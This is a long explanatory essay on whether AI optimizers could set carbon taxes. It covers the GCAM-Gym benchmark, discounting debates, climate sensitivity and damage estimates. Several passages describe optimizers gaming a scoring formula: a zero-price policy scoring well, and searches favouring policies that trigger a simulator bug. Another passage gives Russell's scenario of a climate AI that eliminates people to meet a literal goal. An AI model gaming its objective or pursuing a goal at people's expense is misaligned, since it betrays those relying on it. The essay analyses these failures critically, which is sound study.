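r = −0.40 · max(0, T − 1.5)² − 0.30 · 10C − 0.15 · G − 0.15 · 5 · max(0, ΔE − 0.05)

The first penalty applies when the temperature, T, exceeds 1.5°C, and grows with the square of the excess. The second uses carbon tax revenue as a share of economic output, C, as a rough proxy for the cost of the policy. The proxy is rough because a government can return the revenue to its citizens, and because a carbon price high enough to end all emissions would raise no revenue, making the policy appear free. G measures how unevenly emissions per person are spread across five world regions. It doesn't cover inequality within regions or who pays for the policy. The last penalty applies when the rise in electricity prices, ΔE, exceeds 5% in one step.

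Nowhere does the formula mention 2°C. The researchers recorded separately whether each run ended at or below that temperature in 2060.

The researchers compared seven methods, each in three settings with ten repeats. Each repeat used a different seed, the starting number for a program's random choices. The first two settings used the same simulator and formula and differed mainly in which results the researchers summarised. The third delayed the information reaching the algorithm by one step. Every simulation counted towards a method's limit, even if it crashed. Of 3,210 attempts, 2,493 finished, and nearly all the rest failed for numerical reasons.

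The table gives Zhang and colleagues' results for the first setting. Each score takes the best run from each of the ten seeds and averages the middle half of those runs. Scores are negative because they add up penalties, so the one closest to zero is best.

| Method | How it chooses prices | Runs per seed | Best score | Seeds that reached 2°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | Improves a group of price paths over several rounds | 24 | −0.708 | 10 of 10 |
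| LLM+BO | Starts from ten paths suggested by a language model, then searches as GP-BO does | 24 | −0.847 | 10 of 10 |
| PPO | Reinforcement learning, trained beforehand on a simplified simulator | 5 | −0.850 | 0 of 10 |
| GP-BO | Fits a statistical model to past scores and picks a promising path | 24 | −0.900 | 10 of 10 |
| Random search | Draws rising price paths at random | 24 | −0.918 | 8 of 10 |
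| LLM-ReAct | A language model sets each price in turn | 3 | −1.045 | 6 of 10 |
| Fixed paths | Uses three paths written in advance | 3 | −1.229 | 0 of 10 |

CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, had the best score in all three settings. It treats a price path as a point with seven coordinates, one for each step. In each round, it draws six paths at random from a cloud around a central path, runs them through the simulator and ranks them by score. Then it moves the centre towards the better paths and reshapes the cloud. If the best paths combined higher early prices with lower later ones, the next draws would favour that combination. A path that crashes the simulator gets a very poor score, so the search moves away from it. At six runs per round, the 24 runs gave CMA-ES four rounds.

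Zhang and colleagues do not test why the winning algorithm did best. One plausible reason is that it spends most of its runs refining paths that already work, whereas random search does not use its scores to choose new paths and, under the rules that generated its paths, could never set a price above 310 a tonne. But the winning algorithm had only four rounds, which left little time to reshape its paths. Its search began around a flat price of about 59 a tonne, and some of its advantage may have come from that starting point. Running it again from other starting points would show how much.

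LLM-ReAct used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol as its language model. At each step the model received the state of the simulated world, a label for the task and its last three actions and scores, and it returned a price. It reached 2°C in six of ten seeds in the first setting and in eight of ten in each of the others. The first two settings had the same simulator, formula and timing of feedback, so the increase from six to eight may only reflect variation in the model's answers, although the task label could also have affected them. Its low score can't be fairly compared with that of CMA-ES, which had eight times as many runs. LLM+BO, which used a language model to suggest starting paths, had a better average than GP-BO alone, but a statistical test found no reliable difference between them. LLM+BO also began with ten paths and GP-BO with three, so the number of starting paths could matter as much as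 their source.

### A good score for charging nothing

PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, set the carbon price at zero in all 150 of its runs. Simulated warming reached 2.256°C in 2060 in every run, which is above the target. PPO still scored higher (−0.850) than GP-BO (−0.900), which found a path that met the target in every seed.

The formula explains how this can happen. At 2.256°C the climate penalty for the last step is 0.40 × 0.756², or about 0.23 points, compared with 0.40 × 0.5², or 0.10, at exactly 2°C. Missing the target by a quarter of a degree therefore adds only 0.13 points in that step. Carbon tax revenue worth 1% of output adds a cost penalty of 0.03 points in each step, or 0.21 over all seven. GP-BO's cheapest paths to 2°C typically raised about 1.3% of output, for a cost penalty of around 0.27 points over the seven steps. Cooler decades before 2060 would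 offset some of that, but the added cost penalty can easily exceed the reduction in the climate penalty.

PPO and GP-BO scored close together, and the uncertainty range for GP-BO just reaches PPO's score. CMA-ES met the target in every seed and scored −0.708, better than charging nothing, partly because its cheapest paths to 2°C needed revenue of only about 1% of output. PPO trained only on the simplified simulator and stayed fixed afterwards, so its zero price did not come from optimizing on the full version. Its result shows that the formula ranks doing nothing above many policies that meet the target, but not that an optimizer with enough runs would settle on doing nothing.

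A minister who looked only at the scores would have preferred PPO to GP-BO without learning that one of them had no climate policy. Designers could change the ranking by adding a large penalty for ending above 2°C, but someone would have to decide how large.

### A faulty check inside the simulator

In the simulator, one policy found by GP-BO led to a temperature of −0.66°C in 2060. Carbon dioxide fell to 114 parts per million, less than half its pre-industrial level, which no carbon price could achieve in 35 years.

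Zhang and colleagues traced the problem to a step that was meant to check whether the simulator had solved its equations properly but also changed the simulation. When they ran the same policy without that step, the temperature came to 1.96°C and carbon dioxide to 468 parts per million. For the policy with no carbon price, leaving out the check made much less difference, raising the temperature from 2.256°C to 2.291°C. These were diagnostic runs, and the researchers do not claim that removing the check gives correct results.

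They also found that the software could fill a gap in the climate data with the previous year's value, and that 57 of the completed runs contained values outside the benchmark's declared limits. The same faults may explain another odd result. The fixed paths put a price on carbon, yet all ten of their completed runs ended at 2.415°C, warmer than the world with no carbon price. The researchers had also not established which period the temperatures are measured against, so the benchmark's 2°C may not be the same as the Paris Agreement's.

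A fault like this does more harm in a search than in an ordinary forecast. An analyst who saw −0.66°C would throw the result out, but the scoring formula applied no climate penalty to that temperature for 2060. The corrected figure would have lowered the score by about 0.09 points. An algorithm searching for high scores is therefore likely to favour policies that raise their scores by triggering an error. It is unknown whether this happened often in GCAM-Gym, but its list of the best available trade-offs between cost and warming did include policies with temperatures below zero.

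Correcting the scores afterwards would not repair the rankings. CMA-ES used the scores from its first round of paths to choose its second, so a fault that inflated one early score would have changed which paths the later rounds tested. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a valid ranking of the methods needs new runs on a working simulator. Until someone does them, the lead of CMA-ES applies only to this archive of runs, and the prices it found can't be taken as advice on what to charge.

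### From the simulator to the world

Even a simulator without software faults simplifies the world. Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Simulation for Environmental Policy Synthesis*, support this line of research but say that a solution can be only as valid as the simulator behind it. They worry most about climate tipping points, where there is little past experience to base models on and an algorithm might recommend a dangerous policy because the simulator omits the danger.

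Whether an algorithm found a good policy for the simulated world is a separate question from whether that policy would be good in the real one. Researchers can sometimes answer the first question exactly. They tested the AI Economist, a reinforcement learning system for income tax, on a problem so simple that economists already had a formula for the best tax. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, it learned a tax schedule that matched the formula closely. GCAM is too complicated for such a formula, so the researchers who used it could only compare the algorithms with one another, and nobody knows how far the best of them fell short of the optimal policy.

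The second question is harder, but researchers can make progress by testing a policy in models other than the one that produced it. In an example the survey takes from central banking, Hinterlang and Taenzer (2024) trained a program to set interest rates in a model fitted to American data, then tried the resulting rules in eleven other models of the economy. Inflation and output varied less under these rules than under a standard one. That is better evidence than a high score in the original model, though models built by the same profession can share mistakes. GCAM-Gym used only one version of one model, so a carbon price path that did well in it could do badly under different assumptions about how strongly the climate responds to carbon.

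Simulated failures may be more useful than simulated successes. Rudd-Jones and colleagues argue that it is easier to be sure one path is undesirable than to prove another is optimal, so an algorithm could help governments by mapping what to avoid. PPO's zero price is useful in this way because it revealed a weakness in a scoring formula before anyone had written it into law.

But the simulators leave out the political difficulty that made delegation attractive. In GCAM-Gym the carbon price always takes effect, and neither GCAM-Gym nor AYS includes voters, lobbyists or a parliament that can repeal the tax. Both simulators already give the program the powers that its supporters want a government to give it. A path from CMA-ES is scored as if it will stay in force for 35 years, so a cement company deciding whether to build a cleaner plant can't use the simulator to find out whether it will.

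## What goal would the machine be given?

A government that delegated its carbon tax to an AI system would have to give the system a formula to maximize. Measurements can supply parts of the formula, such as how much a $60 tax reduces emissions, but they cannot determine how much a flood in 2100 should count against the price of petrol this year. GCAM-Gym's designers chose its weights, and those weights ranked a zero carbon price above many policies that met the 2°C target.

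### A limit or a balance

Parliament could tell the program to keep warming below a fixed limit at the lowest cost, which economists call cost-effectiveness analysis. Or it could ask for the policy that minimizes the combined cost of cutting emissions and of damage from the remaining warming, which is cost-benefit analysis. The two instructions can lead to different policies even when everyone agrees on the facts. The numbers below are invented and are in trillions of today's dollars.

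| Warming | Cost of cutting emissions | Damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| 2.5°C | 14 | 32 | 46 |
| 3°C | 6 | 46 | 52 |

If parliament sets a 2°C limit, the program's plan includes $30 trillion of spending on cutting emissions. If the goal is instead to minimize the combined cost of emissions cuts and climate damage, the plan allows 2.5°C of warming, because preventing the last half-degree would cost $16 trillion and avoid only $12 trillion of damage.

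With a warming limit such as 2°C, the program doesn't have to put a price on damage, but only because politicians have already decided how much warming is too much. The program must still decide when to cut emissions, and a high discount rate makes waiting look cheaper. A 2°C limit also doesn't reward the program for holding warming to 1.8°C. If 2°C becomes unreachable, the limit doesn't specify whether the program should aim for 2.1°C or accept 3°C.

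Cost-benefit analysis can compare any two outcomes, but it needs a money value for every kind of harm, and its results depend even more on the discount rate. Suppose a lower rate raised each damage figure in the table by half but left the cost of cutting emissions about the same, because most of that cost comes earlier. The totals would become 60, 62 and 75, and the program would choose 2°C after all.

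### Why a later dollar counts for less

Damage of $1,000 in 100 years is worth about $226 today at a discount rate of 1.5%, $138 at 2%, $52 at 3% and $8 at 5%. Raising the rate from 1.5% to 5% therefore cuts the present value by a factor of about 30. For damage 20 years away, the same change only halves it. The choice of rate matters far more for climate policy than for most public spending.

Economists often derive the rate from a formula named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

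r = δ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and δ is pure time preference, the yearly rate at which people's welfare counts for less simply because it comes later. The term η measures aversion to inequality, or how quickly an extra dollar loses value as the person receiving it gets richer. If someone's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them when η is 1, and a quarter as much when η is 2.

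After t years of growth, people consume (1 + g)^t times as much as today, so an extra dollar adds (1 + g)^(−ηt) times as much to their welfare as it would today. Pure time preference multiplies this by (1 + δ)^(−t). When the rates are small, the combined effect is close to discounting at δ + ηg a year.

The formula thus discounts future losses both because they come later and because people will probably be richer by then. If climate change made people poorer instead, g would be negative and r could be too. With a negative r, a dollar lost in 2100 would count for more than a dollar lost today.

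### Stern and Nordhaus

The best-known dispute over these numbers followed the economist Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate economics for the British government. Stern saw no good reason to value future people's welfare below our own, except the risk that humanity goes extinct first. He therefore set δ at 0.1% a year, which, taken literally, implies about a one-in-ten chance of extinction within a century. He set η at 1. *Debating Climate Economics* (2019) gives his preferred discount rate as 1.4%, which implies that g was about 1.3%.

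Quiggin (2006), in *Reviewing the Stern Review again*, complained that a newspaper article had confused a near-zero δ with a near-zero discount rate for money. Stern used a near-zero δ but still discounted future dollars, because he expected later generations to be richer.

William Nordhaus, the American economist who built the DICE model and won a Nobel prize, blamed the review's conclusions on "an extreme assumption about discounting". He preferred to choose δ and η so that the formula matched the returns investors earn, which were well above 1.4%. A good argument for doing so is that it accounts for what the money could earn elsewhere. At Stern-like rates, it is worth spending $226 today to prevent $1,000 of damage in a century. But $226 invested at 5% would grow to almost $30,000 over that time, and future people would rather have that than avoid a $1,000 loss.

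The people hurt by the warming would have to receive the money, though. No government has set up a fund that would invest it for a hundred years and then pay them. Without such a fund, we can either prevent the damage or spend the $226 on ourselves.

Market returns also can't be used to tell which values of δ and η are right. If investments return 5% and consumption grows by 2% a year, a δ of 1% and an η of 2 fit the data, but so do a δ of 3% and an η of 1. The two pairs imply different views about how much future people matter.

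*Discounting Nordhaus* objects to using market returns at all. In the classical theory of growth, the Ramsey formula describes how the owners of capital save, so setting δ and η from the return on capital makes the government adopt their preferences, which others in society may not share. This objection depends on accepting the classical theory, but it shows that letting the market decide is a choice about whose preferences to follow.

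Stern's low δ can also be challenged on ethical grounds. *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review* cites a tradition dating back to the philosopher David Hume, in which it is acceptable to care more about those close to us than about strangers. On this view, it is reasonable to give a unit of welfare in a distant generation less weight than one today, and the article suggests that most of the world's public would agree. A survey could test whether they do, but not whether people living now are entitled to decide how much their descendants count.

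### From a percentage to a carbon price

In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published new values for the social cost of carbon, which the government has since withdrawn. Cost of Carbon's *EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases* lists them in 2020 dollars. A tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 does $120 of harm at a discount rate of 2.5%, $190 at 2% and $340 at 1.5%. For a tonne emitted in 2050, the figures are $200, $310 and $480. These discount rates are near-term rates, and the agency let them vary with economic growth, as the Ramsey formula requires.

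If a law required a program to set the carbon tax equal to the social cost of carbon, lowering the discount rate by one percentage point would nearly triple the tax. The program could calculate the tax correctly at each discount rate, but those calculations would give it no basis for choosing a rate.

Official American estimates have moved even further. Global ELR's *EPA Releases Updated Elevated Estimates for the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2024) reports that earlier estimates of $1 to $7 used discount rates of 3% to 7%, while the Biden administration's interim figure of $51 used 3%. The lower estimates also left out most harm outside the United States, and including it can raise an estimate about sevenfold. Whether a national carbon tax should reflect harm to foreigners is another question that cannot be answered with a climate model.

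In slides for Vermont's climate council, EPA (2024) cited both discounting and an improved scientific basis for the rise from $51 to $190. It acknowledged that its estimates still left out many kinds of climate impact.

### Does a poor person's dollar count for more?

The reasoning behind η applies between people as well as between generations. If an extra dollar matters less to our richer descendants, it should also matter less to a rich person today than to a poor one. Equity weighting builds this into the damage estimate by multiplying each person's loss by

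w = (y₀ / y)^η

where y is that person's income and y₀ is a reference income. Take $40,000 as the reference. A dollar lost by someone living on $2,000 a year then counts as $20 if η is 1 and as $400 if η is 2. Without weights it counts as $1.

Quiggin says Stern's approach treats a 1% change in income as equally important no matter when it happens or to whom. By this principle, a $20 loss for a farmer earning $2,000 matters as much as a $400 loss for an office worker earning $40,000.

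An economist who uses η to discount losses in a richer future but adds up today's losses dollar for dollar is applying η inconsistently. One practical defence is that a government that valued a poor foreigner's dollar at $20 could do more good by sending cash abroad than by taxing carbon, and no government runs the rest of its budget that way. But if the government doesn't send the cash, a poor farmer abroad still bears the loss from climate change.

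Someone must also choose the reference income. This choice scales every weight equally, so it doesn't change which policy ranks highest, but it changes the social cost of carbon in dollars and therefore the tax a program would base on it.

Raising η can push the carbon price up or down. With growth of 1.3%, raising it from 1 to 2 increases Stern's discount rate from 1.4% to 2.7%, which gives less weight to damage in the distant future. With equity weights, a higher η also makes harm to poor countries count for more, which pushes the carbon price up. The usual model also uses η to measure aversion to risk, so a higher value gives more weight to a small chance of catastrophe. A single number can't represent the views of someone who cares a great deal about inequality but little about risk.

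### Deaths, species and people not yet born

To include deaths in a cost-benefit calculation, economists usually ask what people would pay to reduce a small risk of dying. If 10,000 people would each pay $500 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $5 million to prevent one expected death. Poor people can afford to pay less, so a program using local figures would count a death in Bangladesh for less than a death in Britain. To avoid this, its designers would have to choose one figure for the whole world.

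Species are harder to value, partly because many people think they matter regardless of what humans would pay for them. What humans would pay may also change. In *An Even Sterner Review*, Sterner and Persson (2008) argue that as factories produce more goods while nature stays the same or declines, natural goods will become more valuable relative to everything else. This counteracts discounting. Suppose a wetland will be lost in 100 years, and the loss would be worth $1,000 at today's values. At a discount rate of 5%, it counts as about $146 if the wetland's relative value rises by 3% a year, and $8 if it doesn't rise. Sterner and Persson used Nordhaus's DICE model to examine how such price changes affect the best level of emissions cuts. Their method still requires a starting price for the wetland.

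The size of the future population raises a problem that discounting does not address. Suppose one policy leads to 9 billion people with a welfare of 10 each, and another to 10 billion with 9.5 each. A program that maximizes total welfare picks the larger population (95 billion against 90 billion), while one that maximizes average welfare picks the smaller. Modellers often avoid the question by taking population from a standard projection, so no policy in the simulator can change how many people are born.

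### Asking for a set of trade-offs

A program could leave some of these judgements to people by returning several policies instead of one. A team at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands took this approach with JUSTICE, which keeps only the policies that no other policy beats on both temperature and economic output.

In *Exploring Equity of Climate Policies using Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Biswas, Osika and colleagues (2025) grouped a simulator's 57 regions under 12 learners to save computing time. Every simulated year from 2015 to 2300, each learner chose how far to cut emissions and how much income to save and invest. The researchers ended up with 22 policies.

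The researchers examined three of the 22 policies closely. The "Climate Policy" began with the lowest economic output, but faster growth after 2150 brought it level with the single policy from RICE50+, an established model. The "Economic Policy" had the highest output and the most warming. The "Compromise Policy" passed 2°C of warming by the end of the 2100s and reached about 3.5°C by 2300, more than many governments would accept as a compromise.

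It also spread emissions more evenly between regions than the other two or RICE50+ did. Biswas and colleagues suggest that the Climate Policy spread them less evenly because it may have required developing countries to limit emissions they needed for growth. But equal emissions are not the same as a fair share of the costs, and the researchers say fair policy design would need separate objectives for equity.

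The Compromise Policy slightly outperformed RICE50+ on both temperature and output. The two models calculate warming differently, so this small advantage is weak evidence that JUSTICE has a better search method. A more useful result is that setting up the optimization differently changed the recommended policy, which a minister who received only the RICE50+ answer would not have known.

Labels can influence which policy people pick from the set. The researchers gave the name "Climate Policy" to one that led to slightly higher temperatures than the coolest of the 22 but had much higher output, because they considered that a good trade-off. That may be sensible, but a minister from a low-lying island might disagree.

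The scoring formula contains judgements too. JUSTICE rewards the inverse of the temperature rise, 1/T, so warming from 3°C to 4°C lowers the score half as much as warming from 2°C to 3°C. GCAM-Gym squares the excess over 1.5°C, so the same step from 3°C to 4°C lowers the score twice as much. JUSTICE therefore gives less weight to an extra degree when the world is already hot, which is when many people would worry about it most.

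The search can also miss reasonable compromises, because each run maximizes a weighted sum of the two scores. Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on climate and output. None beats another on both, but the search would never select (4, 4). If the weights add up to 1, its weighted sum is always 4, while at least one of the extremes gets 5 or more. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* therefore calls the published set an approximation of the real range of trade-offs.

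Biswas and colleagues do not recommend any of the 22 policies. All 22 assume drastic cuts starting in 2015, which the researchers call infeasible, and no one had yet tested whether negotiators would find the set useful. The set leaves out deaths and species, although the researchers criticize older models for neglecting them. A TU Delft poster shows a broader plan, with separate goals for temperature, the cost of cutting emissions, climate damage and growth. Each added goal makes the set more complete but harder for a parliament to read.

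A set of trade-offs suits a program that advises. If the program is to set the tax by itself, someone must first choose one of the 22 policies or write a rule for choosing.

### A program that takes its goal literally

Leaving something out of the objective can be more dangerous than giving it the wrong weight. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019), of the University of California, Berkeley, imagined a superintelligent climate control system told to return carbon dioxide to its pre-industrial level. It might conclude that the solution was to "reduce the human population to zero".

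An AI system could eliminate people without being hostile to them. If its score depends only on carbon dioxide, a world with no people can score as well as one with clean energy, and the system will choose whichever it can reach sooner. A rule against killing might not prevent this. Wells, in *Could asking A.I. the wrong question lead to humanity's downfall?*, reports Russell's argument from a BBC radio interview that the system might persuade people to have fewer children, which would obey the rule but eventually lead to the same result.

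The roboticist Rodney Brooks objects that a machine clever enough to subvert society would understand the harm it was causing. Russell replies in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* that the machine might well understand the harm, but that harms missing from its objective would not affect its choices. This is a good answer for a system that maximizes a fixed formula, like those in the climate simulators. It is less clearly right about language models, which learn from human writing and can respond to what a request means.

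Russell says in Sean Carroll's podcast episode *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans* that a person asked to drive someone to the airport knows not to get there at all costs. A current language model can infer limits of this kind. A minister who asked one to restore pre-industrial carbon dioxide would hardly need to specify that the plan must not kill the population. Russell's scenario is therefore a poor description of what would happen if a ministry consulted a chatbot today.

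A language model could infer a limit without reliably acting on it. Russell told CNN (2023) that nobody knew whether language models had internal goals. A more ordinary risk is that a model might recognize every unstated limit but omit one when writing a scoring formula for a separate optimizer, such as those in GCAM-Gym. The omitted limit would then have no effect on the search.

The reply also works best where nearly everyone agrees. Almost all human writing implies that a climate plan should not kill people, but people disagree about whether δ should be 0.1% or 2%, and about how much a poor farmer's dollar should count. Even Russell's second example is partly disputed, since some people favour smaller families for environmental reasons and others find the idea offensive. If a language model inferred a discount rate from a minister's request, that rate would favour one side of a dispute,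 possibly without the minister noticing.

Russell proposes that we stop giving machines fixed objectives. He told CNN that 8 billion people "all want somewhat different things", so a system should start out uncertain about what people want and try to help them get it. One way it could learn is by watching what people do. Using this method to set the discount rate would raise the dispute between Stern and Nordhaus again, because people show how much they value later money by saving and investing. The system also could not watch the people who will live with most of the damage, because they have not been born.

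## Which scientific inputs are disputed, and how much do they change the answer?

A program that sets a carbon tax needs figures for how strongly the planet responds to carbon dioxide, how much harm warming does and how much it costs to avoid. The first is a question of fact, unlike the discount rate, which Parliament could set by a vote. Specialists agree that people are warming the climate, but they disagree widely about some of these figures.

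### What specialists agree on

*Summary for Policymakers*, by Allan, Arias and colleagues, which summarizes the IPCC's 2021 report on the physics of climate change, calls the human influence on warming "unequivocal". Its best estimate is that people had warmed the earth's surface by 1.07°C by 2010–2019, compared with 1850–1900, with a likely range of 0.8°C to 1.3°C. The sun and volcanoes changed the temperature by at most about 0.1°C in either direction, and the climate's own random variation by at most about 0.2°C, which is too little to explain the warming. Carbon dioxide in the air rose by 47% between 1750 and 2019, to its highest level in at least two million years.

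Satellites provide another check by measuring the earth's energy imbalance, the difference between the energy arriving from the sun and that going back to space. The planet warms when more energy arrives than leaves. *Earth trapping more heat than forecast* (Sherwood, Meyssignac and Mauritsen, 2025) reports that the imbalance more than doubled in 20 years. An annual update by Forster and colleagues, described in CleanTechnica's *How a record high energy imbalance is driving global warming* (2026), puts human-caused warming at 1.37°C in 2025, with temperatures rising by 0.27°C a decade.

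It is less certain that the warming has sped up. Foster and Rahmstorf argued in 2026 that it has accelerated significantly. RealClimate (2026), a blog by climate scientists, accepts some evidence of acceleration but treats it as a weaker finding than the warming itself.

It would be an error to tell a program that people have caused no warming. But specialists disagree about how much warming results from doubling carbon dioxide, and some defend 2.5°C while others defend 4°C.

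### How much does doubling carbon dioxide warm the planet?

Climate sensitivity is how much the planet warms if the carbon dioxide in the air doubles and the climate then has centuries to adjust. Allan and colleagues give a best estimate of 3°C, a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C and a very likely range of 2°C to 5°C.

The extra carbon dioxide traps heat, and the surface warms until the planet sends enough extra energy to space to restore the balance. If the doubling traps F watts per square metre, and each degree of warming sends L watts per square metre back to space, the sensitivity is

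S = F / L

Doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere initially reduces the heat escaping to space by roughly 4 watts per square metre, and the planet warms until it makes up the difference. If each degree of warming lets an extra 1.6 watts per square metre escape, the planet warms by 2.5°C. If each degree lets only 1 watt escape, it warms by 4°C. A disagreement of 0.6 watts per square metre per degree is therefore enough to cover the whole likely range of warming.

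Clouds are the main reason L is hard to pin down. Low clouds reflect sunlight, so if warming thins them, more sunlight gets in and each degree of warming restores less of the balance. Scientists can't work out L from past temperatures alone, because aerosols, tiny particles that come largely from burning fuel, have cooled the planet by an uncertain amount. The observed warming of about 1.1°C could be 1.2°C of warming from greenhouse gases minus 0.1°C of cooling from aerosols, or 1.8°C minus 0.7°C. Both fit within the IPCC's ranges, but the second implies a more sensitive climate.

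James Hansen, a former NASA climate scientist, thinks aerosols have hidden a lot of warming. In *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2025), he and Kharecha say with more than 99% confidence that climate sensitivity is substantially above 3°C. They argue that aerosol cooling grew stronger between 1970 and 2005, contrary to the IPCC's best estimate, and that the IPCC relies too heavily on climate models.

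An earlier paper by Hansen's team put sensitivity at 4.8°C, give or take 1.2°C, based largely on how much the earth warmed between ice ages and the warm periods after them. The independent blogger Rovang compares the estimates in *Climate Sensitivity* and notes that Cooper and colleagues (2024) used the same ice-age record and got 2.1°C to 4.1°C. They corrected for the pattern effect, which is the influence of the geography of warming on how strongly clouds and other feedbacks respond. The two ranges overlap only between 3.6°C and 4.1°C, which makes it hard to share Hansen's 99% confidence.

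*Yes, 2026 is on Track to be the Hottest Year* (Hansen, Kharecha and colleagues, 2026) bases its forecast on high climate sensitivity. A record year would only weakly support high sensitivity, since El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, can also raise a single year's temperature.

Some researchers have argued for low sensitivity because the planet warmed fairly slowly in the first decade or two of this century. In *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint*, Myhre, Hodnebrog and colleagues (2025) say an unusual pattern of Pacific temperatures may have misled these researchers. Myhre and colleagues found that the overall trend in the energy imbalance is little help in estimating sensitivity, so they looked separately at the two flows behind it. As the surface warms, it gives off more heat, but the planet also absorbs more sunlight as ice melts and clouds change.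 Satellites recorded strong trends in both flows from 2001 to 2023.

Models with a climate sensitivity below 2.5°C showed very weak trends in both flows, and every model at or below 2.93°C fell outside the satellite range. A sensitivity of 2.5°C would fit only if scientists had underestimated the recent warming effect of cleaner air by at least half.

Bimpiri, Hocking and Mauritsen (2026), in *Climate models with moderate climate sensitivity best simulate the magnitude*, compared models with the size of the imbalance instead and concluded that those with sensitivities of 3°C to 5°C match it best. They used 239 runs of 30 models, while Myhre and colleagues compared the yearly totals with one run per model. The record imbalance of 2023 was higher than in any of the single runs but within the range of the larger set.

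The two studies make a sensitivity of 2°C or 2.5°C look less likely, but they are not independent because they use the same satellites and the same generation of models. Only 10 of Bimpiri's 30 models matched the observed trend. Some of the others matched the average imbalance because they started too high and ended too low, and the errors cancelled out.

Scientists also disagree about why the models underestimate Earth's energy imbalance. One possible explanation is that clouds are reacting to warmer seas, in which case the imbalance could keep growing and warm the planet faster. In Live Science's *Earth's energy imbalance is much more extreme than climate models show*, the climate modeller Yukimoto says his team's results contradict that explanation, and another scientist suggests that the way aerosols affect clouds may be the key factor. Douville (2026), in *Constraints on Climate Change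 Stabilization Based on Observations of Earth*, describes the gap between models and observations as still debated.

Rovang thinks most of the serious disagreement about climate sensitivity is now between about 3°C and 4°C, and that neither figure would justify waiting to act. In one set of simulations he cites, a sensitivity of 3°C and moderate emissions lead to 3.1°C of warming by 2300. This is a good argument against doing nothing until the sensitivity is known, but a program that must choose between a tax of $60 and one of $110 still needs the number.

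### From warming to lost income

The damage function, which turns warming into economic loss, adds at least as much uncertainty. A simple version is

D = a × T²

where T is the warming in degrees, D is the percentage of world output lost and a is the loss at 1°C. Squaring the warming makes each further degree cost more than the last. Suppose carbon dioxide doubles and the climate has fully adjusted, so that warming equals sensitivity. For two illustrative values of a, the losses are:

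| Climate sensitivity | Loss if a is 0.35% | Loss if a is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5°C | 2.2% | 6.3% |
| 3°C | 3.2% | 9% |
| 4°C | 5.6% | 16% |

Using the highest sensitivity instead of the lowest multiplies the loss by about 2.6, and using the larger coefficient instead of the smaller one multiplies it by about 2.9. Together, the two changes multiply the loss by more than seven.

These inputs can change a carbon tax by a similar amount. Warming is roughly S × log₂(C/C₀), where C is the carbon dioxide in the air and C₀ is its pre-industrial level. With the damage function, this makes the harm from one more tonne proportional to a × S². If a program would charge $50 a tonne using the smallest numbers in the table, it would charge about $366 using the largest. The real gap would be somewhat smaller, because much of the extra warming in a highly sensitive climate arrives late and discounting reduces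 its weight.

Squaring the warming is also a guess about losses at temperatures that no modern economy has experienced. A function that cubes the warming can give the same 3.2% loss at 3°C, but at 6°C it gives 25%, compared with 13% for the squared version.

Some estimates of climate damage add up effects such as lower crop yields and higher cooling bills, but they may leave some out. Others compare incomes in the same place in hotter and cooler years. This can capture effects nobody thought to list, but the effects of one hot year differ from those of a hot century. Over decades, farmers can reduce the harm by switching crops, but groundwater that gets them through one drought may run out after ten droughts.

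The answer also depends on how long the harm lasts. If factories make up the lost production the following year, the long-run loss is small. If warming slows economic growth from 2% a year to 1.8%, the economy after 75 years is about 14% smaller than it would otherwise have been.

In a 2024 working paper, the economists Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig estimated that 1°C of warming lowers world output by about 12%, twelve times the larger coefficient in the table. They used swings in global temperature instead of each country's temperature, and they attribute the larger estimate to extreme weather, which they say follows global temperature more closely. But there is only one global temperature a year, so the method has few observations, and an oil crisis in a hot year could distort the result.

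### A 19% loss and the data from Uzbekistan

In April 2024 the journal *Nature* published *The economic commitment of climate change*, by three researchers at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) in Germany. They projected that climate change would cut world income by 19% by 2049. Scimex's *Climate change is set to drop the world's income by 19%* reported that this loss was six times the cost of keeping to the Paris climate targets. The researchers used data from more than 1,600 regions over about 40 years. They estimated how long weather affects growth, instead of assuming that the effect is either brief or permanent.

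Some of the data for Uzbekistan were wrong. According to PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025), the figures for 1995–1999 had been converted at the market exchange rate instead of being adjusted for local prices. Figures from 2000 onwards came from a different source, so the economy appeared to change abruptly between 1999 and 2000. Kun.uz's *Nature journal retracts high-profile climate study after major data errors found* (2025) describes a false collapse of nearly 90% in 2000, which does not appear in official figures.

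One country can matter this much because extreme values can strongly affect a statistical model's estimates. If income seems to fall by 90% in a year with unusual weather, the model may attribute part of the fall to the weather and apply that effect to the whole world. Thomas Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang found that leaving out Uzbekistan cut the projected loss for 2100 from 62% to 23%, and the mid-century loss from 19% to 6%. Eos notes that the 23% figure is closer to earlier research.

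Christof Schötz, a researcher at the Technical University of Munich and at PIK, separately pointed out that the study treated neighbouring regions as more independent than they were, which made its results look too certain. Neighbouring regions often go through the same recession, so ten of them don't provide ten independent pieces of evidence.

The PIK team corrected the Uzbek data, added controls for unusual trends and allowed for links between regions up to 500 kilometres apart. Their central estimate fell only slightly, from 19% to 17%, but the likely range widened from 11–29% to 6–31%. Kotz, Levermann and Wenz withdrew the original paper on 3 December 2025, acknowledging in *Retraction Note* (2025) that the changes were too substantial for a correction. The revised version had not yet gone through peer review.

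The critics got 6% by removing Uzbekistan and otherwise keeping the original method, while the PIK team got 17% by keeping Uzbekistan and changing the method. PIK says that leaving Uzbekistan out of the revised analysis gives results within the main range of uncertainty, which suggests that the new method depends less on one country. Schötz told Retraction Watch (2025) that his objection still stood, because distant regions can also belong to the same economic zone. The PIK team replied that the links they had measured weakened with distance.

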